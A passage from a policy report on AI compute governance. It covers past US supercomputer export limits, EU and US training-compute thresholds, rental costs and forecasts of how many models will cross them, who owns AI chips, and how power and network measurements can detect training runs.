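Officials considered controlling the network equipment instead. Government and industry experts told GAO that this would be extremely difficult because the equipment was cheap and factories in many countries made it. Regulators of frontier AI have an advantage because the fast links in a large AI cluster are expensive and its chips come from very few designers and factories. This advantage is weaker for smaller clusters.

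### How officials justified the new limits

A 1997 law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the limit. The president had to report on whether other countries could supply computers between the old limit and the new one, describe all potential military uses of those computers, and assess the effect on national security. GAO reviewed these reports and repeatedly found them inadequate.

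The president's August 2000 report named only 22 military uses. Goodman's 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit released from control. The president's report discussed clusters but did not mention that they had already passed the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found similar gaps in the case for the next increase.

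The evidence for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS was the weakest. A coalition of American computer companies asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Industry representatives told defence officials that 32-processor servers based on Intel's new Itanium chip would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign rivals would win Chinese customers if the limit wasn't raised. The president's report named ten manufacturers of such servers, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. A market-research firm found that no such server had shipped in the first quarter of 2002.

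The Commerce Department could have investigated foreign supply itself, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. The department's own data showed little sign of a large market. In 2001 it received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

GAO also found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. It saw this as a reason to study the risks before freeing such machines from export controls. The State Department accepted that the president's report had gaps but thought high-performance computers could no longer be controlled effectively. It argued that most weapons work was already possible on uncontrolled machines, though sometimes more slowly.

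To support its case, the Commerce Department cited GAO's statement from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and took more effort, and that a higher limit would let their owners avoid both drawbacks. The two positions are compatible. Goodman and colleagues had pointed out that forcing an adversary to spend more time and money has some value even if the adversary eventually succeeds. A limit that adversaries can get around can therefore be worth keeping, but officials need to know how much delay it causes, and nobody had measured that.

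MTOPS was widely seen as an outdated measure, but the law required its use. The State Department warned in 2002 that one proposed replacement, adjusted gigaflops, had the same problems. In 2006 the government switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit floating-point operations and gives more weight to the specialised processors of traditional supercomputers.

### From machine speed to training compute

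The long-run fall in the price of computing weakened the export limit more than any single glut did. Officials raised the limit during the technology boom of the late 1990s and again during the slump of 2001–02. Used computers made enforcement harder, but the main reasons for each increase were faster processors and machines that contained more of them. A shortage might have delayed some increases, but by 2002 ordinary machines would still have caught up with the supercomputers of 1991.

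The last increase offers some support for the prediction that companies will lobby for looser rules in a slump. Computer makers asked for a higher limit in a weak market and got one within five months. But they had also complained about the limits in better years, and most other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of 33 states, wanted to stop controlling computer hardware. The increase is a clearer warning about relying on sellers' forecasts. Officials relaxed the rule because sellers predicted that large numbers of machines were coming, and the machines arrived later than predicted.

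Training thresholds are less exposed to the problem that ruined the MTOPS limit. They count the total computation used to train a model, so linking many slow machines doesn't help a developer stay under the threshold, provided that someone adds up the work done on each machine. Crossing a threshold also triggers duties instead of blocking a sale, and a government can impose duties on a developer even when computers are easy to buy. The 12 million TPP limit of November 2026 is more like the old rule, but it counts chips across linked data centres, so it covers the clusters that the MTOPS limit missed.

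The other half of Goodman and Wolcott's test still applies to training thresholds, because better algorithms can leave a fixed threshold above the amount of compute that dangerous abilities require. Raising the threshold because large training runs have become common would repeat what happened with the MTOPS limit, which the government raised as faster computers became common while repeatedly failing to study what the newly decontrolled machines could do.

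Some experts wanted to make such adjustments automatic. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured an index. Later proposals would have tied the limit to sales of mass-market processors or to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers. For AI, a regulator could cover the 100 largest training runs each year, which would keep its workload steady in both a glut and a shortage. But a dangerous model could drop off the list because other developers had used more compute. One official raised a similar objection with GAO, saying that a sales index would ignore national security.

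## Training thresholds: cost calculations and forecasts

The MTOPS limit failed because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Lawmakers have since set fixed thresholds for the computation used to train a model: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. When the price of compute falls, more developers can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, though what such a run can produce stays the same.

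### The laws and their duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Such risks are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market (European Commission, 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties also apply to openly released models.

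The limit only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the limit. If a glut brought many more harmless models over the limit, the Commission could release their developers from the extra duties, but it would have to consider each case.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU delayed other parts of the Act in 2026, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

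California's SB 53 has two levels of duty, set out in the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report its risk assessments, including those for models it uses only internally.

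New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A 2026 amendment brought it close to the Californian law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and revenue test, and an exemption for companies that only use or host other developers' models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

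### What it costs to reach each limit

An H100 or H200 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training runs achieve much less than this peak, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes between 20% and 60%. At 40%, one chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours, and one of 10²⁶ about 70 million.

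The cost of a run is these hours multiplied by the past year's market rents. The B200 rows are for chips running at an assumed 40% of their 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second.

| Chip and date | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | $12 million | $119 million |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | $16 million | $165 million |
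| H200, late November 2026 | $6.53 | $46 million | $458 million |
| B200, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $7 million | $71 million |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.07 | $28 million | $280 million |

The H100 prices come from a survey of one-year contracts and the H200 price from an index of completed rentals, so part of the gap between them comes from the difference in method. Both B200 prices come from the same index, and on that chip the cost of crossing either limit almost quadrupled in under nine months. Cost also depends on utilisation. An unskilled developer who achieves 20% of peak pays twice as much as the table shows, and an expert who achieves 60% pays a third less.

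These figures cover only the training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says AI companies use "a lot of total compute" for experiments to find the best training methods. A newcomer that rented 7 million GPU-hours and started training without any experiments would probably get a poor model, but it would still have to notify the Commission if it wanted to sell the model in the EU.

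### How long it takes, and why cluster size matters

| Cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | About a year | More than 10 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 58 days | 585 days |
| 50,000 H100s | 6 days | 58 days |
| 5,000 B200s | 26 days | 257 days |

The first row is just above the 757 H100s that the American remote-access rule allows without a licence.

Epoch AI takes 100 days as the typical length of a frontier training run today and estimates that runs longer than about nine months would be poor value for money. It finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers have already made much of the gain available from extending runs. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 2,900 H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP and 29,000 for 10²⁶.

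In March 2026, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two months for $16 million. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same cluster 585 days, more than twice the longest run that makes economic sense. A glut confined to clusters of up to this size would therefore mainly add developers to the EU's list.

Blackwell chips make this barrier much weaker. A cluster of 5,000 B200s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 257 days, just within Epoch AI's nine months, if its links were fast enough. At November's rent the run would cost $280 million, which few newcomers can pay, but at early March's rent it would cost $71 million. The size of the clusters and the high rents of the current shortage therefore both help protect the American limits from a glut of small clusters. Within a chip generation or so, faster chips will mean that size no longer provides this protection.

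### Forecasts of how many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning (2025), forecasts the number of models above several training compute thresholds. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates. They allocated 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of it. They ran this calculation 1,000 times with varied settings to get a median and a 90% range for each year.

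| Limit | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI instead estimated the size of the largest training run from the money invested in its cluster, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then forecast the number of notable models each year and distributed them across the training sizes below that of the largest run. In its median scenario, about 30 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

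Epoch AI's conservative scenario resembles an investment bust. Companies finish the clusters already under construction, spending then levels off, and only about three models a year come close to the compute of the largest training run. Even so, 61 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, compared with 528 in the aggressive scenario, which has a trillion-dollar cluster and many competing developers. A bust would therefore slow the growth of regulators' lists of covered models but not stop it.

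The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model enters the database if, for example, it is widely cited, widely used or expensive. The database covers the largest models well but those far below them poorly, so the forecasts for 10²⁵ FLOP will become too low as the frontier moves further above that threshold. They may also be too low because Epoch AI counts a base model and its later variants as one, while a regulator might count some variants separately. However, both forecasts include models that their developers never offer in Europe or the United States, which makes them too high as estimates of how many models regulators there would cover.

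### How the forecasts have fared

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. They had taken the method's settings from data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a check against other years would be.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Both 33 and 55 fall within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. The forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP look too high so far. Epoch AI forecast about 10 by the start of 2026, but its mid-2025 list had only two, and its estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, was speculative. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than its estimate for Grok 3.

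Transformer's explanation is that the labs put their compute into experiments and more efficient methods instead of ever larger runs. Secrecy is another possible reason, since developers have published fewer and fewer training details. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training the largest models of 2026. If that is right, some of the missing models exist but outsiders can't measure their training compute. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months, which agrees with the forecasts but is not a count.

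Outside estimates are a poor substitute for a developer's own notification. Epoch AI rated its compute estimates as precise for only 9 of the 33 models. It estimated many of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

A regulator also has fewer companies to deal with than models. The 33 models on the list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A tenth model from a company that already has a safety team and a contact at the Commission takes less work to supervise than the first model from an unfamiliar company. In a glut, more of the new models would probably come from unfamiliar companies.

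### What a glut would do to the count

Neither forecast includes rents. Epoch AI's comes closest because it includes chip performance per dollar of purchase price, but this had little effect on the results. Epoch AI's estimates were uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 for chip efficiency and training time, and by a factor of about 300 for investment in 2030.

Kumar and Manning's method doesn't include prices, but two of its inputs can represent the state of the market: the total compute used for training in a year, T, and the largest run's share of that total, s, which they treat as a measure of market concentration. This share is likely to be high in a shortage, because a few big buyers hold most of the chips, and to fall in a glut, because more developers can do large runs.

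In the middle case of their method, the compute spent on all models up to a given size is proportional to that size. Dividing the compute at each size by the size gives the number of models there. Adding these numbers up from a limit L to the largest run gives the number of new models above the limit:

N = (1/s) × ln(sT / L)

In 2023, T was 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest run used 37% of it. From these values, the formula gives 4.3 models above the EU's limit, and the database contains 4. The next table uses T = 10²⁸ FLOP. With that value and a 16% share for the largest run, the formula reproduces Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026.

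| Largest run's share | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (concentrated) | 12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 16% | 32 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 5% (dispersed) | 78 | 32 | 0 | 46 |

Spreading the same compute over more developers multiplies the number of models above the EU's limit by more than six and the number above the American limits by four. It can also leave no models in the highest category, because no single developer has enough compute to train one. Increasing total compute has little effect by comparison. Doubling total compute (T) while s stays at 16% adds only about four models a year.

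Lower rental prices don't increase the number of chips, so a glut raises T only if idle chips are used for training. A glut would act mainly through s, and the effect would fall mostly on the EU. The formula is a simplification and assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute as they did up to 2023. But it suggests that a regulator preparing for a glut should track the number of companies that can rent large clusters more closely than the number of chips the industry ships.

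### What the FLOP count leaves out

A longer list of models is useful only if it includes the risky ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for an effective threshold: training an advanced model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Spreading training over many small sites could undermine the first condition, and more efficient training undermines the second.

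Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP could take between 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher figure is still above the EU's threshold, but the lower one is far below it. Lower rental prices and more efficient algorithms both make a capable model cheaper, but lower prices let more developers cross a threshold, while more efficient algorithms let them build an equally capable model without crossing it.

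Sara Hooker made the best-known case against fixed limits in 2024. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain" and rapidly changing, and described limits written into law as "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler agree that thresholds are "not sufficient" and call them one tool among many. They see capability tests as a supplement to thresholds, not an alternative.

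Their reply deals well with harmless models above the limit, because a closer look can clear them. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the limit, since nobody has a duty to examine them. The Commission's power to designate such models helps only after somebody notices them. The Californian law grants no such power. Its preamble states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and leaves the problem to future legislation.

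Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising alternative. It multiplies a training run's FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date, so a more efficient run counts for more. That gain is hard to measure. The estimates above would put the multiplier after three years between 6 and 149, and a developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to argue for 6.

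### Ways around the count

Some computation that makes a model more capable may not count towards the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. California adds a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the total for the original run. This closes one gap, since developers now use a lot of compute for this later training. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a small company that adapts another developer's large open model appears to have no duties.

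The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like Grok 4, that threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17 times the amount at which the EU presumes a new model is risky. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be much lower. A run of that size cost about $5.5 million at March 2026 rental prices for H100s.

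Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and California's definition does not mention distillation. A developer can also reuse parts of existing models or enlarge a trained one. *Beyond Training* lists these methods among the techniques Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a training threshold.

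The last technique on that list needs no extra training. A developer can give a finished model more compute to answer a question, such as by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold imposes duties based on this compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The same paper notes that the gains can level off; for example, a model of GPT-4's ability might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

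Counting this computation would be awkward because the total would depend on what each user does with the model. A developer can't know before release that one customer will use a thousand times more computation on a question than another.

Training thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after training, and the market affects this gap more than any of the others. Running many independent copies of a model or having it generate longer answers can raise its ability, and small clusters are good enough for much of that work. A glut of small clusters would therefore make these gains cheaper. In a shortage, the same computation is expensive, and companies with paying customers compete for it.

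### Raising the limit, or tying it to the frontier

The Commission must adjust the EU's limit when technology changes, and it can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to reduce the burden on local companies. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change. It may soon have evidence of whether models just above 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless, because every developer who contests the presumption must argue that its model is harmless. If most of these arguments succeed, the limit is probably too low.

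A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest models grew. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a fixed definition for "large-scale" models, those above 10²³ FLOP, and a relative one for "frontier" models, those among the ten largest when they came out. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% ranges extended from 6 to 35.

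The count is stable because, for such a rule, N is ln(10)/s, which does not depend on total compute. A relative limit therefore works well under steady growth but poorly when concentration changes, as it would in a glut. In the table, the count rises from 5 to 46 as the largest run's share falls from 50% to 5%.

Relative limits also have two practical problems. The first is that a developer may not know whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what its rivals do while the model is being trained. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the limit for three months at a time, which would help with short runs but not with one that takes nine months. The second is that the size of the largest run is often secret. If Grok 4 were the largest known run, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator then learned of a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit would rise to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and new models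 trained with an amount of compute between the two limits would no longer be covered, even though they would be no safer than before.

California will review its definitions every year from 2027. Under the law, officials should consider whether developers can tell in advance if the definitions cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour a fixed limit, if officials carry out the review.

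### Revenue and spending tests

The $500 million revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. It works well in a shortage, when nearly everyone who can afford 10²⁶ FLOP is also a large company. In a glut, it could exempt the developers that the glut had brought over the threshold. At the B200 rental price of early March 2026, a start-up with no sales could have done a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for $71 million. It would have had to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it would not have needed a plan for catastrophic risks. Because the test counts only revenue, this would have been true even if the start-up had raised a billion dollars from investors.

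A revenue test can also release a company from the rules for large developers during a crash. A developer whose revenue drops below $500 million no longer counts as a large developer the following year, even though its models are as capable as before and it may have less money to spend on safety.

According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. That was a sensible attempt to close the distillation gap, because a distilled model can be expensive even if it is well below any FLOP limit. The amended definition has only the 10²⁶ FLOP limit.

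The amount of training allowed under a dollar limit depends on the price of compute. In early March 2026, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on rented B200s. In late November it would have bought only 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore do almost four times as much training in March before reaching the limit, although the risk of a given model was the same. The limit also shifts in the wrong direction, because in a glut, when more developers can train powerful models, each of them can do more training before any duties begin. In a shortage the limit applies to smaller runs, though few developers can then afford dangerous ones.

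The long-run fall in prices makes this worse. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $100 million will buy more than three times as much computation in three years. More efficient algorithms would weaken the dollar limit further. They would also weaken a FLOP limit, but falling prices would not.

Spending is also harder to verify than computation. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so somebody must decide what an hour on them costs, and a company that rents from its own investor may pay an artificially low price. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting a standard price per FLOP, but its dollar limit would then be equivalent to a FLOP limit.

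## Monitoring: who holds the chips and what can be measured

A regulator can enforce a training threshold only on developers it can find, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are usually too rough to replace a developer's own report. To check those reports, the regulator needs access to the sites that hold large amounts of compute and a way to tell what the chips there are doing. A glut or shortage mostly affects access, since a power meter works the same way in both. A glut adds owners and tenants to track, while a shortage makes the regulator depend on a few powerful ones.

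### Who owns the chips

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The five largest hyperscalers held 71% of compute at the end of 2025, so they are the obvious place for a regulator to start. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with about 25% of all compute sold since 2022. Roughly three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself, so a regulator who relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss most of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

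Monitoring only the five hyperscalers would miss more than 4 million H100 equivalents. That is enough computing power for 87 clusters of 50,000 H100s, each of which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Many of these chips are surely in smaller groups, and some belong to well-known companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" customers.

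Epoch AI sorts chips by owner, not location. A separate project maps large data centres but covers less than half of the estimated total. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025.

The ownership estimates rest mainly on the revenue that chip vendors report. A vendor records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before anyone switches them on. The headline figures leave out unsold stock. Second-hand sales bring the vendor no revenue, so they don't appear directly in the estimates. These gaps matter little while big buyers take chips straight from the factory and keep them. In a glut, more chips would sit in warehouses or change hands, so the estimates would become less reliable.

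### Owners that build their own models

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Parent company |
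| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Mostly the parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | Its own data centres |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 40% of the world total. About half of that was at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own. A know-your-customer rule would not cover this internal use, because there is no customer. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers' duties to cover internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by failing to name itself as a customer.

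A shortage widens this gap. The largest developers sign contracts for most of the new chips, and some start buying chips instead of renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Their chips would be easy to locate, but fewer would be rented from an independent provider.

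Outsiders also find it hard to tell what an integrated company does with its chips. Google divides them among DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products, including search and advertising, and doesn't publish the split. This is why the upper estimate of DeepMind's compute use is two and a half times the lower one. A regulator could know about every Google data center and still be unsure whether DeepMind had enough chips for one large training run or several.

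Even where a developer rents, its provider may not be independent. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity or revenue-sharing rights and certain consultation or control rights, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff also found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers. Their main concern was competition, but these terms also matter for monitoring. A provider with such a partnership may know much more about a training run than an ordinary cloud provider would, but it also profits when the run succeeds.

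The terms of these deals can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in April 2026, after which OpenAI no longer received a share of revenue when Microsoft hosted its models. A regulator checking whether a provider's report is independent would therefore need current contracts, not just a list of partners.

### From the owner to the final user

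Most large tenants rent from one or two companies for years, but longer rental chains exist. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft resells some neocloud capacity, and CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus shows that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. The following chain is hypothetical, but every link in it has a real counterpart.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
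|---|---|---|
| Investment company that owns the chips | How many there are and who operates them | Who rents them |
| Neocloud that runs the building | Chip-hours, power, network traffic and its direct customer | Which lab its customer serves |
| Hyperscaler that resells the capacity | The lab's identity, contract and bills | What happens inside a building it doesn't run |
| AI lab | Its own jobs and its subtenant's name | Who owns the subtenant, and what it is computing |
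| Subtenant | Its own jobs | – |

The neocloud has the best measurements and the lab has the best idea of who the final user is, but three contracts separate the neocloud from the subtenant. Modest losses of information at each step add up. If, hypothetically, the parties to each contract passed on the right information 90% of the time, the neocloud would correctly identify the subtenant only 73% of the time.

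Subletting puts another party between the chips' owner and their user, possibly without the owner's agreement. The startups that The Information described as quietly subletting may only be worried that investors might take surplus servers as a sign that business is going badly. But if a startup also hides the sublet from its provider, the provider's records will attribute the subtenant's work to the startup.

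Online marketplaces create a similar problem with much shorter rentals. A server's owner lists it, and a customer may rent it for a few hours. The marketplace has the customer's account and payment details, but it can't easily tell whether the same person is renting elsewhere under another name.

Short tenancies make more work for a regulator even if nobody hides anything. A regulator responsible for 100 clusters would have about 20 new tenants to look into each year with five-year contracts, but 1,200 if every tenant stayed for a month. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so a correct record of its chips should stay correct for years.

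A bankruptcy can make it harder to track who owns chips and who rents them, because both the chips and the rental contracts may pass to new parties. When creditors sell the chips, the ownership record stays accurate only if someone updates it, which nobody did for used mining cards. If a tenant goes bankrupt, American law generally lets it transfer its contract to someone else, even if the contract forbids this, provided that the newcomer can show it will perform its side. This requirement mostly tests whether the newcomer can pay. Export rules still apply, but the provider could end up with a tenant that it didn't choose and has little time to check.

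### What bills, power and network traffic can show

A cloud provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training from the invoice alone, without looking at the customer's code. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can do at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the customer's total can't exceed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer therefore didn't reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ on these chips but could have reached the EU's 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues call this upper limit a theoretical compute budget. They also want providers to record the rate of use, which would help expose a training run split among several providers.

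A provider can look at power use and network traffic to find out what kind of work the chips did. In training, thousands of chips perform the same step together and then exchange results. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second. Questions from the public arrive at irregular times, so the power use of a model answering them has no such cycle. The model also sends data to the internet constantly, while a training run mostly exchanges data inside the cluster.

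*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that traffic between the chips of a single server may not help much in telling training from inference, because both divide work among the chips. The number of chips in a job is a good clue when a cloud company monitors ordinary customers, but a poor one when a government or a single company controls the whole data centre, because it can present one large job as many small ones.

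Four recent studies give accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari used the counters that a GPU's software reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single GPU and recorded the current while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but compared the current with earlier recordings of the work the operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter covering a whole facility.

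| Research | Where it measured | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy | Nine types of GPU |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU's power cable | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | One H200 |
| Kimpson | One GPU's power cable | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training | One H200, 23.4 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power meter | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data |

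These results are better than the 95% that earlier classifiers had reached when Heim and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers who run the workloads themselves get tidier data than a busy data centre would produce, and that warning still applies. Nobody in this group has published results from a real cluster of thousands of chips.

Chip counters cost nothing to read, but the operator controls the software that reports them. The inspector would own the cable probes but would have to fit one to every chip. Each site needs only one facility meter, and Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second would be enough. An ordinary electricity meter that records use every 15 minutes would be far too slow.

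Operators can lower these detection rates by disguising training, but the methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The only disguise that defeated the simulated facility meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train a small model to the same standard. If that held for large models, the cost of the disguise would depend on the rental price of compute, so a glut would make it less expensive, though still expensive. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s, the extra compute would have cost $66–190 million at the rents of early March 2026 and $260–750 million at those of late November.

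### False alarms and changing tenants

A regulator also needs to know how many of its alarms will be false. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. A meter that classifies activity in five-minute windows produces 288 results a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means nearly three false alarms a day at every site. Combining a whole day's readings works better. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run and still detect at least 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise.

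Kimpson's probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One event is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 5,000 raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 13,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause. A glut would add to the inspectors' work even if the equipment were just as accurate, because more sites and more jobs mean more false alarms.

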